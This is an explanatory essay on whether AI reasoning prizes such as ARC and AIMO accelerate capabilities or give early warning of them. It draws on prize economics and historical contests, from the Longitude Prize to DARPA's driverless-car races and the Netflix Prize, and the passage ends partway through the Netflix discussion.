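# Prizes for AI reasoning: do they speed up capabilities or reveal them, and how should safety funders design them?

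## What a reasoning prize is and the three effects it can have

Prizes for AI reasoning are public contests that pay whoever builds a system that can solve problems it has not seen before. The two best known are the ARC Prize, for programs that work out the unstated rules of coloured-grid puzzles and small games, and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize), for models that solve olympiad mathematics problems. Both have offered prize pools above $1 million since 2024, and both pay only winners who make their methods public.

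Deciding whether to sponsor contests like these is difficult for funders who want to make AI safer. Reasoning on unfamiliar problems is a general ability, as useful for breaking into computers as for designing experiments, and many people who work on AI safety would prefer it to arrive later, when we have better ways to control it. ARC Prize lists "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among the goals of its 2026 contest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can learn roughly any skill a person can. But ARC Prize also describes its mission as guiding researchers, industry and regulators, and regulators can learn a good deal from a hard test with honest scoring. Funders have to judge whether their money would mainly speed up the ability or mainly show people how far it has come.

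### Prizes and grants

An inducement prize is money or honour promised in advance to whoever reaches a stated goal. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel, rewards work already done. The ARC and AIMO contests are inducement prizes, but the ARC Prize also pays for the best papers, which its judges chose in 2024 for the novelty of their ideas, regardless of score. These paper awards fall somewhere between the two kinds.

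A grant-maker picks a team before the work begins and pays for the effort whether or not it succeeds. Picking the team first also lets the grant-maker set conditions, such as a delay before publication or a right to stop the project if it turns out to be dangerous. The sponsor of an inducement prize doesn't need to know who the entrants are, which is an advantage when the goal is clear and nobody can say who will reach it or how. However, the sponsor has almost no control over entrants until they claim the prize.

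Entrants also carry most of the cost. Leverage is their total spending divided by the prize money. If 500 teams each put in time and computing worth $4,000 for a $1 million purse, the leverage is 2. A sponsor who only wants the result will see high leverage as a bargain. A sponsor worried about speeding up the capability can treat leverage as an upper limit on the extra effort each prize dollar drew towards it, since some of the teams would have done the work anyway.

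### The ARC Prize and the AIMO Prize

François Chollet, the engineer who created the programming library Keras, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system picks up skills its makers did not prepare it for. He later founded the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation (no relation to the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation) with Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists the prize money as $20,000 in 2020, $100,000 in 2022 and again in 2023, and $1.1 million in 2024. The 2026 contest offered $2 million. Of the three tests so far, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use static grids, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games. These games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so the player must work out what counts as winning (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3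 Competition* sets aside $850,000 for the games, including $700,000 for the first eligible program to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ARC-AGI-2 contest ended with the results of December 4, 2026, that the $700,000 remains unclaimed, and that the foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027.

In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the input grid contains a framed rectangle with holes in it and some coloured shapes that are the wrong size for the holes. The correct output is the framed rectangle alone, with each shape resized to fill the hole with the same outline. The solver has to infer this rule from a few pairs of before-and-after grids, then draw the output for a new input, with two attempts allowed. The next puzzle follows a different rule. Knowing historical facts or vocabulary doesn't help. The foundation kept a puzzle only if at least two members of the public had solved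 it, and the median attempt in its trials took a little over two minutes.

XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm in London, set up the $10 million AIMO Prize in 2023 "to spur the open development of AI models that can reason mathematically". According to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, half the fund will go to the first model to perform in an approved competition at the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school pupils attempt six problems over two days. Smaller progress prizes lead up to it, starting with school-competition problems of medium difficulty and moving on to national-olympiad level. An easy example of this type of problem is to count the ways ten dominoes can cover a board two squares wide and ten long (the answer is 89). Real contest problems are far harder. The main progress contests mark only the final answer and ignore the argument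 behind it, which mathematicians would normally find unsatisfactory. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who advises the prize, defended this in a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), arguing that on these problems even the right answer should be hard to get. The grand prize also requires a written solution that an expert panel can grade, and in June 2026 AIMO Prize (2026) opened a further contest on six IMO-style problems, with experts grading the proofs. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an announcement from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), puts this year's turnout at over 4,000 teams and the money awarded at over $2.5 million.

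### How a contest runs

The organisers begin by writing problems and dividing them up. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes how the 1,000 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 were split into 400 easy ones for practice, 400 harder ones on which researchers could check their own progress, and two unpublished groups of 100. Problems that organisers keep from entrants and use only for scoring are called a hidden test set. One of the two unpublished groups was only "semi-private", because the foundation used it to score commercial models over the internet, and a company could in principle have kept a copy of what its servers received. The Decoder reports that the foundation has opened 25 environments to the public for the games.

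Entrants then submit a program rather than a list of answers. Both contests use Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. In the 2024 ARC contest, each program had to work through the 100 private puzzles in under 12 hours, on a machine with a single graphics processor and no internet connection. Without a connection, a program can't leak the hidden problems or send them to GPT or Claude, so entrants have to build on models they can run themselves, using downloadable parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

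Kaggle scores each team's program and posts the result on a public leaderboard, usually many times as the team revises its work. Each score reveals a little about the hidden problems. A team that keeps only the changes that raise its score will gradually fit its program to those particular problems without ever seeing them. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the contests of 2020 to 2024 gave out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles. The usual remedy is a second hidden set. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation used 120 puzzles for the running leaderboard and another 120 for the final ranking (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

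Prizes can reward rank or reaching a fixed level. AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize* split a $1.048 million pool between the two in 2024. Up to five top teams shared $253,952 according to the final hidden ranking, if they met a minimum standard. The rest was for the first team to solve 47 of 50 problems on both the running and the final set, and it rolled over into the next year's pool if no team did. According to a post in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), the award for solving 47 problems had reached $1,589,248 by the third contest, about double the amount in the first.

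Finally, a prize can lead entrants to publish their work. The AIMO rules require winners to release their code, method, data and model parameters. Under the 2026 ARC rules, entrants must publish before they receive their official private score, and must give up nearly all rights over code they wrote themselves. The ARC-AGI-3 contest also paid $37,500 at the end of June and the same again at the end of September to leading teams that published while the contest was still running. The first AIMO winner, a French non-profit called Numina, won $131,072 and released its model, its training scripts and a collection of more than 800,000 problems with solutions, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024).

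### Speed-up, spread and early warning

Speed-up is how much earlier a capability arrives because of the prize. If a capability appears in March and would have appeared in September without the prize, the speed-up is six months. Researchers can look up the March date, but they have to estimate the September date because it depends on the counterfactual (what would have happened without the prize). The speed-up can also differ between capabilities. A system that solves the puzzles at any cost and a free model that solves them on one cheap processor may arrive years apart, and a prize could hasten the cheap model without affecting the expensive one.

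It would be good evidence of speed-up if an entrant reached some level before anyone outside the contest, using a method that nobody outside was pursuing. Records that a frontier lab (one of the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) began a line of work because of the contest would also be good evidence. Rising scores after a prize opens are much weaker evidence, because entrants build on downloadable models that improve every few months for reasons unrelated to the prize, so scores would have risen somewhat anyway. If a frontier lab reached the same level before any entrant, using its own methods, that would be evidence against speed-up at the frontier.

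Spread means the passing of methods, code or data from contest entrants to the rest of the field. It tends to leave public evidence, such as a later article that cites the winning method or a company that lists the winner's dataset among its training material. A citation may be only a courtesy, so the more convincing evidence is an experiment in which researchers remove the borrowed part from the later system and measure how much worse it does. Borrowing by frontier labs is hard to trace. Chollet and Knoop say they made open sharing a condition of the ARC Prize because those labs had stopped publishing most of their research. A lab can read every winning entry without disclosing what it borrows, and entrants can't read the lab's code. A lack of visible borrowing by frontier labs is therefore poor evidence that none took place.

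A contest gives early warning when people who can act on information about a capability get it sooner than they otherwise would. To show that this happened, an investigator would need a dated score that gave outsiders information they could not already have found in a company's announcement. Because many scores go unread, the investigator would also need some sign that a person with a decision to make, such as an official or the head of a security team, saw the score in time to use it.

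The score must also be roughly right, which takes work with current models because a model's result depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and much of it consists of improving the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company tripled its model's score without changing the model itself. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and condense a long history. Anyone who had relied on the lower score would have thought the model much weaker than it was, so the score would have failed to warn them of what the model could do.

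A single contest entry can have all three effects. Imagine that a small team publishes a way for a cheap model to solve puzzles that had needed an expensive one. An official who reads about it learns that people with little money can now get this ability. Other researchers copy the code. If a frontier lab then applies the method with a thousand times the computing power and gets a stronger model months before its own research would have produced one, spread has led to speed-up. The contest's leaderboard would not show that speed-up, because the lab did not enter. If the lab had already worked out the method in private, publication would not have advanced the frontier, though it might still have helped smaller developers catch up.

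### The test and the money

A contest combines a test, which is a set of problems with a way of scoring them, and prize money for doing well on it. A sponsor can fund either one separately. The first ARC puzzles came out five years before the first million-dollar ARC contest. Frontier labs also take the test without competing for the money. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists verified results separately from the Kaggle contests, and in 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores in the documents that accompany their new models. Test conditions can differ greatly. In 2024 the foundation ran a second ranking for programs that called commercial models, where an entry could use up to $10,000 of computing, compared with about $10 in the prize contest.

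A sponsor therefore needs to compare three situations: no test, the test without prize money, and the test with prize money. The test accounts for any change between the first and second, and the money accounts only for the further change between the second and third. A sponsor who puts up prize money is mainly responsible for that further change. If a lab tunes its model to ARC-AGI because customers compare published scores, it might well have done so without the prize money. The two effects are easier to separate for the AIMO Prize, because the olympiad is decades older than the prize and any lab can try its model on the year's problems without entering an XTX Markets competition.

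The separation isn't perfect. A million-dollar prize gets a test into the newspapers, and some labs may report their scores on it only because the contest made it famous. A public leaderboard is also a kind of inducement prize, even without money, because it promises honour to those who do well. A sponsor who wants warning of new capabilities without encouraging a race could pay for hidden problems and careful scoring but offer no prize money. Publishing the ranking would still give developers something to compete for.

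## Estimating what would have happened without the prize

When a team wins a prize, the sponsor learns that the goal was achievable, but not whether the prize sped up the work. The winner may have been working on the problem already, and a rival outside the contest may have been only a few months behind. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, Williams describes estimating what would have happened without the prize as the fundamental problem in judging prizes.

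A large number of entrants doesn't show that a prize caused their work either. In 1895 the publisher of the Chicago Times-Herald sponsored a contest for motor cars, when the car business seemed to be centred in Europe. *Prepared Statement by Molly Macauley at a House Science Committee Hearing* recounts the publisher's surprise at how many Americans wrote in. Most of them were already building cars and knew nothing of one another's work. The contest was useful because it revealed this existing field, but anyone who only counted entrants would have credited the prize with creating it.

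People also tend to remember the prizes that worked, and leaving out the others makes prizes look more reliable than they are. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool met the technical specification within a year, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, and Williams reports that Whirlpool never received the prize.

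### Longitude and other famous cases

The standard success story is the Longitude Prize. In 1714 an Act of the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's east–west position at sea to within half a degree. It also created a Board of Longitude, which could make research grants of up to £2,000. According to History of Information, two solutions arrived at about the same time, nearly fifty years later: the astronomer Tobias Mayer's tables of the moon's movements and John Harrison's marine chronometer, a clock that kept accurate time at sea. Harrison then quarrelled with the authorities over the conditions and had to wait until 1773 for part of the money, as Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas note in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011).

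Two solutions in quick succession might mean that the prize drew able people to the problem from different directions, or equally that astronomy and clockmaking had both advanced far enough by 1760. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, used data on chronometer inventors to argue that the prize attracted key inventors and that the Board's progress payments helped fund their research. In an earlier version of the study, Nicholas (2015) reported that the timing of those payments had no systematic influence on entry or patents. Both can be true, because a payment can keep one clockmaker at work without attracting another. But neither finding shows when the chronometer would have been invented without the prize.

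The economic historian Zorina Khan thinks cases like this have misled people. Her *Inventing Prizes* surveys evidence on inventors and prizes from Britain, France and the United States. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review by the research group Rethink Priorities, summarises her main complaints. Most prizes offered in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were never awarded. Judges often decided in private and inconsistently. The winners were also a poor sample of the important inventors, because a really valuable invention earned more in the market than any prize would pay, so its inventor had little reason to compete for one.

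Kudymowa and colleagues reply that inventors today can usually take a prize and keep their patents, so the best inventors don't have to choose between them. This reply is weaker for the ARC and AIMO contests because they require publication, which gives a team a good reason to stay out if its method is worth more as a trade secret than the prize money. If Khan is right, these contests should attract academics, hobbyists and small companies and miss some of the strongest work.

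### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The best evidence on whether prizes cause innovation comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which from 1839 held a national show almost every year and gave prizes for new machinery such as ploughs and reaping machines. Its engineers tested the machines, for instance by measuring how hard the horses had to pull each plough. Brunt and colleagues collected the records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards up to 1939, then matched them against British patents for the same types of machine. Because the society announced its prizes a year ahead, the researchers could check whether a type of machine attracted more entries and patents in the years when it had more prizes.

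A society may offer prizes for whatever is fashionable, which makes their effect hard to estimate. If reapers are improving quickly and the society responds with a medal for them, reaper patents will rise afterwards with or without the medal. But from 1856 to 1872 the society followed a fixed three-year rotation, set in 1855: machines for tillage and drainage, then machines for growing and harvesting crops, then machines for preparing crops for market and feed for cattle. Without the prizes, inventors had no reason to make breakthroughs on that schedule. If reaper patents rose whenever reapers were eligible, the prizes were probably the cause.

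The table shows what Brunt and colleagues found for the rotation years. They compared each type of machine with itself over time, allowing for its own long-run trend. The last column counts only patents whose owners paid £50 to keep them in force after three years, a rough sign that the invention had some value.

| Change in the prizes announced | Entrants | All patents | Renewed patents |
|---|---|---|---|
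| Twice as much prize money | +12% | less than +1% | no clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | no clear effect | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +144% | +16% | +23% |
| One more gold medal, holding prize money fixed | no clear effect | +12% | no clear effect |

The estimates for gold medals are less reliable than they look. The society often offered money alongside a gold medal, and once the calculation accounts for that, two of the three effects are indistinguishable from noise. The society also announced only 16 gold medals in the whole century, five of them for harvesting machines after the rotation had ended, so the estimates are based on eleven medals at most.

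Over the full hundred years, neither money nor medals had any clear effect on patents. This is odd, because if fashion were inflating the results, the effect should look larger outside the rotation years. One explanation from Brunt and colleagues is that the rotation gave inventors longer notice. Another is that prizes mattered less once news travelled faster and inventors had other ways to learn which problems were worth solving. If the second explanation is right, a prize should have less effect in a field like AI, where people already know that reasoning is valuable.

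The cash prizes were small. Among winning machines with a known price, the average prize was about £10, while the average machine sold for about £30. Over the whole period, doubling the number of money prizes while holding their average value constant raised entries by 23%, but raising the average value did not attract more entrants. Brunt and colleagues conclude that inventors wanted the society's seal of approval, which they could use in advertising.

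#### New effort or redirected effort

An increase in reaper patents would be weaker evidence that prizes encouraged invention if the same people had just switched from inventing threshing machines. Brunt and colleagues checked for this by tracking individual inventors. Of the 454 people who entered more than once in the rotation years, 95 changed to a different type of machine, and the prizes on offer had no detectable effect on who changed. The prizes also had no detectable effect on switching among inventors who took out several patents.

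These tests are evidence against large-scale switching but don't rule it out. The best estimate was that a gold medal raised an entrant's odds of switching by 50%, but the true figure could be zero or much higher. The tests cover only movement between types of farm machine, so work by an engineer who would otherwise have improved textile machinery would count as new effort.

More surprisingly, when Brunt and colleagues counted only patents by inventors who never entered, an extra gold medal still raised the total by about 20%. They suggest that the prize list showed everyone in the trade where to look for profitable problems. A sponsor who measures a contest's influence only from its list of entrants could miss a good part of it.

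The study is less informative about speed-up. It measures how many patents inventors filed in the year of a show, and some inventors may have held back finished machines until their category's turn came. If so, the prizes would have delayed inventions while appearing to produce a burst of them. Kudymowa and colleagues trust the study's finding that the effect was positive but doubt that much can be learned from it about large modern prizes, which seems about right.

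The society's rotation is still worth copying, because a single contest on one topic has no comparison group. A funder with six candidate topics and money for two contests a year could draw lots for the order and use the topics still waiting to estimate what happens without a prize. Williams recommends field experiments for the same reason.

### Recognition prizes and the evidence since 2022

The evidence for prizes given after the fact is stronger, though it measures something different. Kudymowa and colleagues give most weight to a study by Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), which covered 405 scientific prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. Jin, Ma and Uzzi matched topics whose researchers had won a prize with similar topics whose researchers had not. Over the next five to ten years, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers than the matched topics, received 33% more citations,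 attracted 37% more newcomers and retained 55% more of their existing scientists.

Matching can't rule out that a prize committee may recognise a topic is about to take off before this shows in the publication counts. Much of the growth could also be redirected effort, since a scientist who moves into one topic usually leaves another. Kudymowa and colleagues also cite a citation study in which attention shifted towards prizewinners and away from researchers doing similar work. Still, an award for finished work seems able to enlarge a field. The ARC Prize's paper awards could therefore draw researchers to an idea even if the winners would have written their papers anyway.

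Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation, the farm machinery study by Brunt and colleagues. Little seems to have changed since. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that has run more than 100 prizes and has an interest in showing that they work, reviewed the literature in July 2026 and described the causal evidence as "still emerging". The main causal study in its review was also the one by Brunt and colleagues. Randomised trials have tested narrower questions, such as whether to pay one winner or several, but everyone in those trials took part in a contest, so we can't use them to estimate what people would have done without one.

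### What leverage leaves out

Sponsors often quote leverage because it is easy to calculate and usually makes the prize look good. The best-known figure comes from the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for the first privately built crewed spacecraft to reach space twice within two weeks. *X PRIZE Foundation* (Hoyt and Phills, 2007) reports that the 26 competitors together spent more than $100 million, a leverage of at least 10.

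Kudymowa and colleagues found leverage figures for several prizes, ranging from 2 to 50. One source put the Ansari X Prize at 40, so people evidently don't agree on what to count. Their best guess, with 80% confidence, is that the average prize of $100,000 or more has a leverage between 2 and 10. They had not checked the underlying figures, and they suspect that researchers pay more attention to prizes that went well. At least one item on their list is wrong. They say that developing the farm machines cost three times the prize money, but Brunt and colleagues compared the prizes with the sale price of one machine, which is much less than the cost of developing it.

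Even an accurate figure for leverage mixes spending that the prize caused with spending that it didn't. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 500 teams together spending $2 million pursuing a $1 million purse, half of the money would have gone into the same problem anyway, a quarter came from other AI projects, and a quarter came from people who would otherwise have done nothing in AI. The leverage is 2, but the prize added only $1 million of work on its goal, and only $500,000 of that was new to the field. Leverage could also understate the extra effort if the announcement prompts people who never enter to work on the problem, as with the non-entrants in the farm study.

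### Four questions, with the Ansari X Prize as an example

Sponsors will rarely have a rotation scheme to study, but they can still make a rough estimate for a single prize by asking four questions:

1. Who entered because of the prize?
2. What would they have done instead?
3. How fast was the goal approaching already?
4. Who else used the result?

The first two help to estimate how much effort the prize added and where that effort came from. The third is needed to estimate speed-up, and the fourth to estimate spread. The Ansari X Prize is a good case to practise on because several of the people involved have explained what they were doing.

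In *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, Kay counts 26 teams from seven countries that entered. Challenge Works summarises other research in which he classed 18 of them as unconventional, meaning new to the field. Most of those 18 probably entered because of the prize.

The winner is harder to classify. Burt Rutan's company, Scaled Composites, built SpaceShipOne with money from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. According to Drew Ex Machina's *The Spaceflights of SpaceShipOne* (2020), Rutan was considering suborbital craft as early as 1994, began work on this one in April 1996 and moved to full development in April 2001. The prize also dates from 1996, so the dates tell us little about whether it prompted the work. Machine Design states that the prize inspired the craft. But Rutan told The Space Review that he found money immediately when he looked for it in 2001, and that the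 purse would not cover the cost of the programme. Allen, also quoted in The Space Review, said he wanted to do something in rocketry that nobody had done before. Kay puts the winner's spending at about $30 million, so Allen can't have done it for the $10 million purse, although he may well have wanted the fame of winning.

Without the Ansari X Prize, Rutan would presumably have carried on building unusual aircraft. He had a long record of them, including the first to fly around the world without refuelling. The newcomers among the teams would more likely have spent their time and money outside aerospace. According to Challenge Works, Kay concluded that the prize accelerated research already under way. He contrasts it with a later contest for lunar landers, which started new work in an area where nobody had been active.

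A prize can draw in a lot of new work without bringing the goal much closer. If the winner spent $30 million of the $100 million, the other 25 teams spent about $70 million. Suppose the prize caused all of that $70 million and none of the winner's spending. It would then have added $7 of spending for every dollar of prize money, but none of that added spending would have produced the winning flights.

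**How fast was the field already approaching the goal?** The physics was already well understood. National Geographic notes that SpaceShipOne beat by only 13,000 feet an altitude record set 41 years earlier by the X-15, an American rocket plane. The remaining challenge was to do it privately, at a price a rich individual could afford. Rutan's team was close to that, but at least one rival was not. Machine Design pictured the Canadian Arrow team with a mock-up of its craft after the contest had ended.

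The speed-up therefore depends mostly on whether Allen and Rutan would have gone ahead without the prize. Suppose there was an 80% chance that they would have flown anyway, one year later, and a 20% chance that they would have dropped the project, leaving the next team to get there ten years later. The expected speed-up is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 years. With a 95% chance of a six-month delay and a 5% chance of a ten-year delay, it falls to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10, or just under one year. These inputs are guesses, and the estimate is sensitive to them. With the first set of delays, each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that Allen would have dropped the project adds almost a year, so an interview with his advisers would have improved the estimate more than a careful audit of the losing teams.

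**Who else used the result?** XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All* credits the contest with launching a $2 billion private space industry. The clearest link is a licence under which, according to AINonline's *X Prize winner spawns space-tourism project* (2007), Richard Branson's Virgin Group agreed to pay up to $21.5 million over 15 years to build passenger craft based on SpaceShipOne. Several losing teams also planned to continue, including Canadian Arrow under a new name, but plans are weak evidence of use. Virgin signed its agreement before SpaceShipOne made the two flights that won the prize, so it was not waiting for the result of the contest. If Allen and Rutan would have built the craft without the prize, Virgin could probably have licensed it anyway, and the prize deserves little credit for that deal.

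## What earlier AI contests sped up, spread or revealed

The AI contest most like the Ansari X Prize is the Fredkin Prize for computer chess, whose winners also had a rich backer with its own reasons to pay. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin set it up in 1980, with a main award of $100,000 for the first program to defeat a world champion in a regulation match (Peterson, 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*). Smaller awards recognized earlier progress. The builders of Belle, a Bell Labs machine that reached master level in 1983, received $5,000. Five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University received $10,000 in 1989 for Deep Thought, the first machine to reach international master level, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, and Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane split the $100,000, according to the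 Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

Hsu started on computer chess in 1985, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsuing Hsu* (2005). The $100,000 Fredkin prize was already on offer, so it may have been part of the attraction. It can't have mattered much after 1989, when IBM hired Hsu and two teammates to build a machine that would beat Kasparov (Computer History Museum, *Challenging the World Champion*), because IBM had far more than $100,000 to gain. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* puts the winner's share of the 1997 match at $700,000, seven times the Fredkin award, and credits the publicity with adding billions to IBM's market value.

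The prize may have had more effect in the 1980s. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* reports that in May 1988 the students' machine tied for second at the Fredkin Masters Open, in a field of more than 20 masters. Results like that could have helped IBM notice the students. But Hitech, another Carnegie Mellon machine, played in the same event, so IBM would have had other people to hire, and any speed-up was probably a matter of months.

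Monty Newborn, a computer scientist quoted by Peterson, said that competition let good ideas pass from one generation of machines to the next. But most of that competition took place in ordinary tournaments, and it mainly spread fast search through possible moves, which helped with checkers but did little for Go. The 1997 program whose approach looks most modern was TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Another IBM researcher, Gerald Tesauro, developed it, and it had nothing to do with the Fredkin Prize.

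A rating list gave better early warning than the prize did. A Swedish association has long rated chess programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found steady progress on this list from 1984 to 2018, with no jump as large as ten years of normal improvement, so anyone could have projected the trend forward. The winning machine was much harder to follow. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, IBM's team prepared for the rematch in secret, so outsiders knew very little about the new version before it played.

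The list left out specialised machines like Deep Blue. By the list's figures, the best program overtook the best human only in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Deep Blue's one match win in 1997 doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall, but people who watched only ordinary hardware could have noticed several years late what a large budget could do.

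### The Loebner Prize and goals set too far ahead

In 1991 Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, promised $100,000 to the first program to pass a full Turing test, in which a judge can ask about anything to try to tell the program from a person. No program of the time had any chance of passing, so the organisers gave each program a single topic, told the judges not to use trickery, and paid $1,500 to the program that the ten judges ranked as the most human of the six.

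Shieber (1994), a Harvard computer scientist who was one of the contest's referees, describes the result in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The winner, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his program's topic, so its nonsense seemed appropriate. Five of the ten judges took the program for a person. It often repeated a judge's own words with the pronouns swapped, a technique from a 1965 program called ELIZA. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win because he had found the best strategy the rules allowed.

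Shieber objected to the timing of the prize. He compared it with the Kremer prize, which in 1959 offered £5,000 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure of eight. A team won it in 1977. Nobody was seriously trying to build such an aircraft when the Kremer prize opened, so the prize had a clear purpose. The basic science was also well understood, and the remaining work was very hard engineering. Shieber argued that a technology prize needs both conditions.

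To show what happens without the second, he imagined a prize, awarded every year from 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner has springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in twelve months, so the next year's entrants build bigger springs. After 25 years the organisers announce that the field has made little progress, although people studying birds and anatomy have learned a good deal that will matter later.

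Robert Epstein, who ran the 1991 Loebner Prize contest, concluded from it that little had happened since ELIZA. Loebner defended his prize as a way of measuring the state of the art, according to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016). But nearly all the entrants were amateurs, because researchers thought that winning would take time away from their real work, so the scores reflected who entered rather than what the field could do. Later contests dropped the topic limits, but programs could still win with a persona that excused odd replies. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes the 1998 winner as a program that claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island.

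Shieber went further and argued that any test of behaviour easy enough for the programs of his day would be so narrow that it rewarded tricks. He pointed to government-sponsored contests in text analysis, where entrants had turned to simpler methods such as spotting keywords. He wanted judges to reward promising ideas after the fact, as the ARC Prize's paper awards now do. The first part of his argument has held up well. Nobody ever won the $100,000, and the first programs to pass a serious version of the test were general language models developed without any help from the contest. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges had five minutes to choose between a person and GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a character. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The second part was too pessimistic, as the ImageNet contest later showed.

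### Did DARPA create the self-driving car industry?

DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million in March 2004 for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a 132-mile race in October 2005. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. A third contest, in November 2007, was held on the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and avoid other cars. Six finished, with Carnegie Mellon winning $2 million, Stanford $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000.

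The DARPA races worked unusually well for recruiting, and people who took part went on to start much of the self-driving industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving project in 2009 and recruited Chris Urmson from the Carnegie Mellon team and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle. That project became Waymo. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, and other participants co-founded Argo AI, Nuro and Zoox. In Route Fifty's *Want to Solve Society's Most Urgent Problems?*, Kay, who studied the DARPA races and the Ansari X Prize, lists the chance of a new job among the reasons people enter contests.

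It is therefore tempting to say that DARPA caused the industry. The four questions from the Ansari case give a more modest answer.

Carnegie Mellon would have worked on driverless vehicles even without the races. It had done so since the 1980s, partly with DARPA grants, and in 1995 one of its vans steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States. Ernst Dickmanns in Munich had a Mercedes driving itself on motorways at about the same time. Other entrants were new to the field. David Hall ran a loudspeaker company called Velodyne when he entered the 2004 race, and would presumably have kept making loudspeakers if there had been no races. He then developed a spinning laser scanner that gave a car a view in every direction, and most of the vehicles that finished in 2007 carried one.

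The field was progressing, but industry was not yet spending heavily on full autonomy. Carmakers sold systems that kept a safe distance from the car ahead, but had little reason to remove the driver. The distance driven rose from seven miles to 132 in 19 months, partly because teams that had already failed once prepared better. A university project with an annual grant would probably not have progressed so fast.

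Google was the most important user of the result. It had the money and the interest in robotics to begin without DARPA, and Thrun was working there before he started the car project. Suppose there was a 60% chance that some large company would have begun a similar programme two years later, and a 40% chance that nobody would have until five years later, around 2014, when neural networks had made cameras far better at recognising objects. The expected delay to serious investment is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public only in 2020, after replacing much of its early software, and a company that started later could have skipped some of that work. If half the delay in investment had carried through to the public service, the races brought that service forward by about a year and a half.

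These numbers are guesses, but it's hard to choose plausible ones that imply no speed-up or make DARPA responsible for the whole industry. Part of the speed-up came from ordinary research funding rather than the prizes, since DARPA gave eleven teams contracts worth up to $1 million each before the 2007 race.

On its own, the 2004 race was misleading as an early warning. The best vehicle stopped after 5% of the course, which gave little reason to expect five finishers the next year. Only the second race showed how quickly the teams were improving. Mainly companies looking for engineers acted on this. Nevada passed the first American state law on driverless cars in 2011, after lobbying by Google, whose cars had already been on public roads for two years.

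### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD-by-post rental company, offered $1 million to the first team to predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings for entrants to learn from, and more than 40,000 teams registered. Netflix measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error, an average that counts large misses more heavily than small ones. Its own system had an error of 0.9525 stars on the final test set. In 2009 a merger of several teams reduced the error to 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. A rival group matched this score but submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

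Most of the useful work came in the first year. By late 2007 a team of AT&T researchers had achieved an 8.43% improvement, which earned a $50,000 progress prize. Netflix started using two methods from that entry. One was matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the lists match. The other was a kind of neural network. The final winning entry combined hundreds of models, and Netflix never used it in full. Netflix engineers said in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. The business had also changed, because customers were now streaming films and Netflix could see what they watched.

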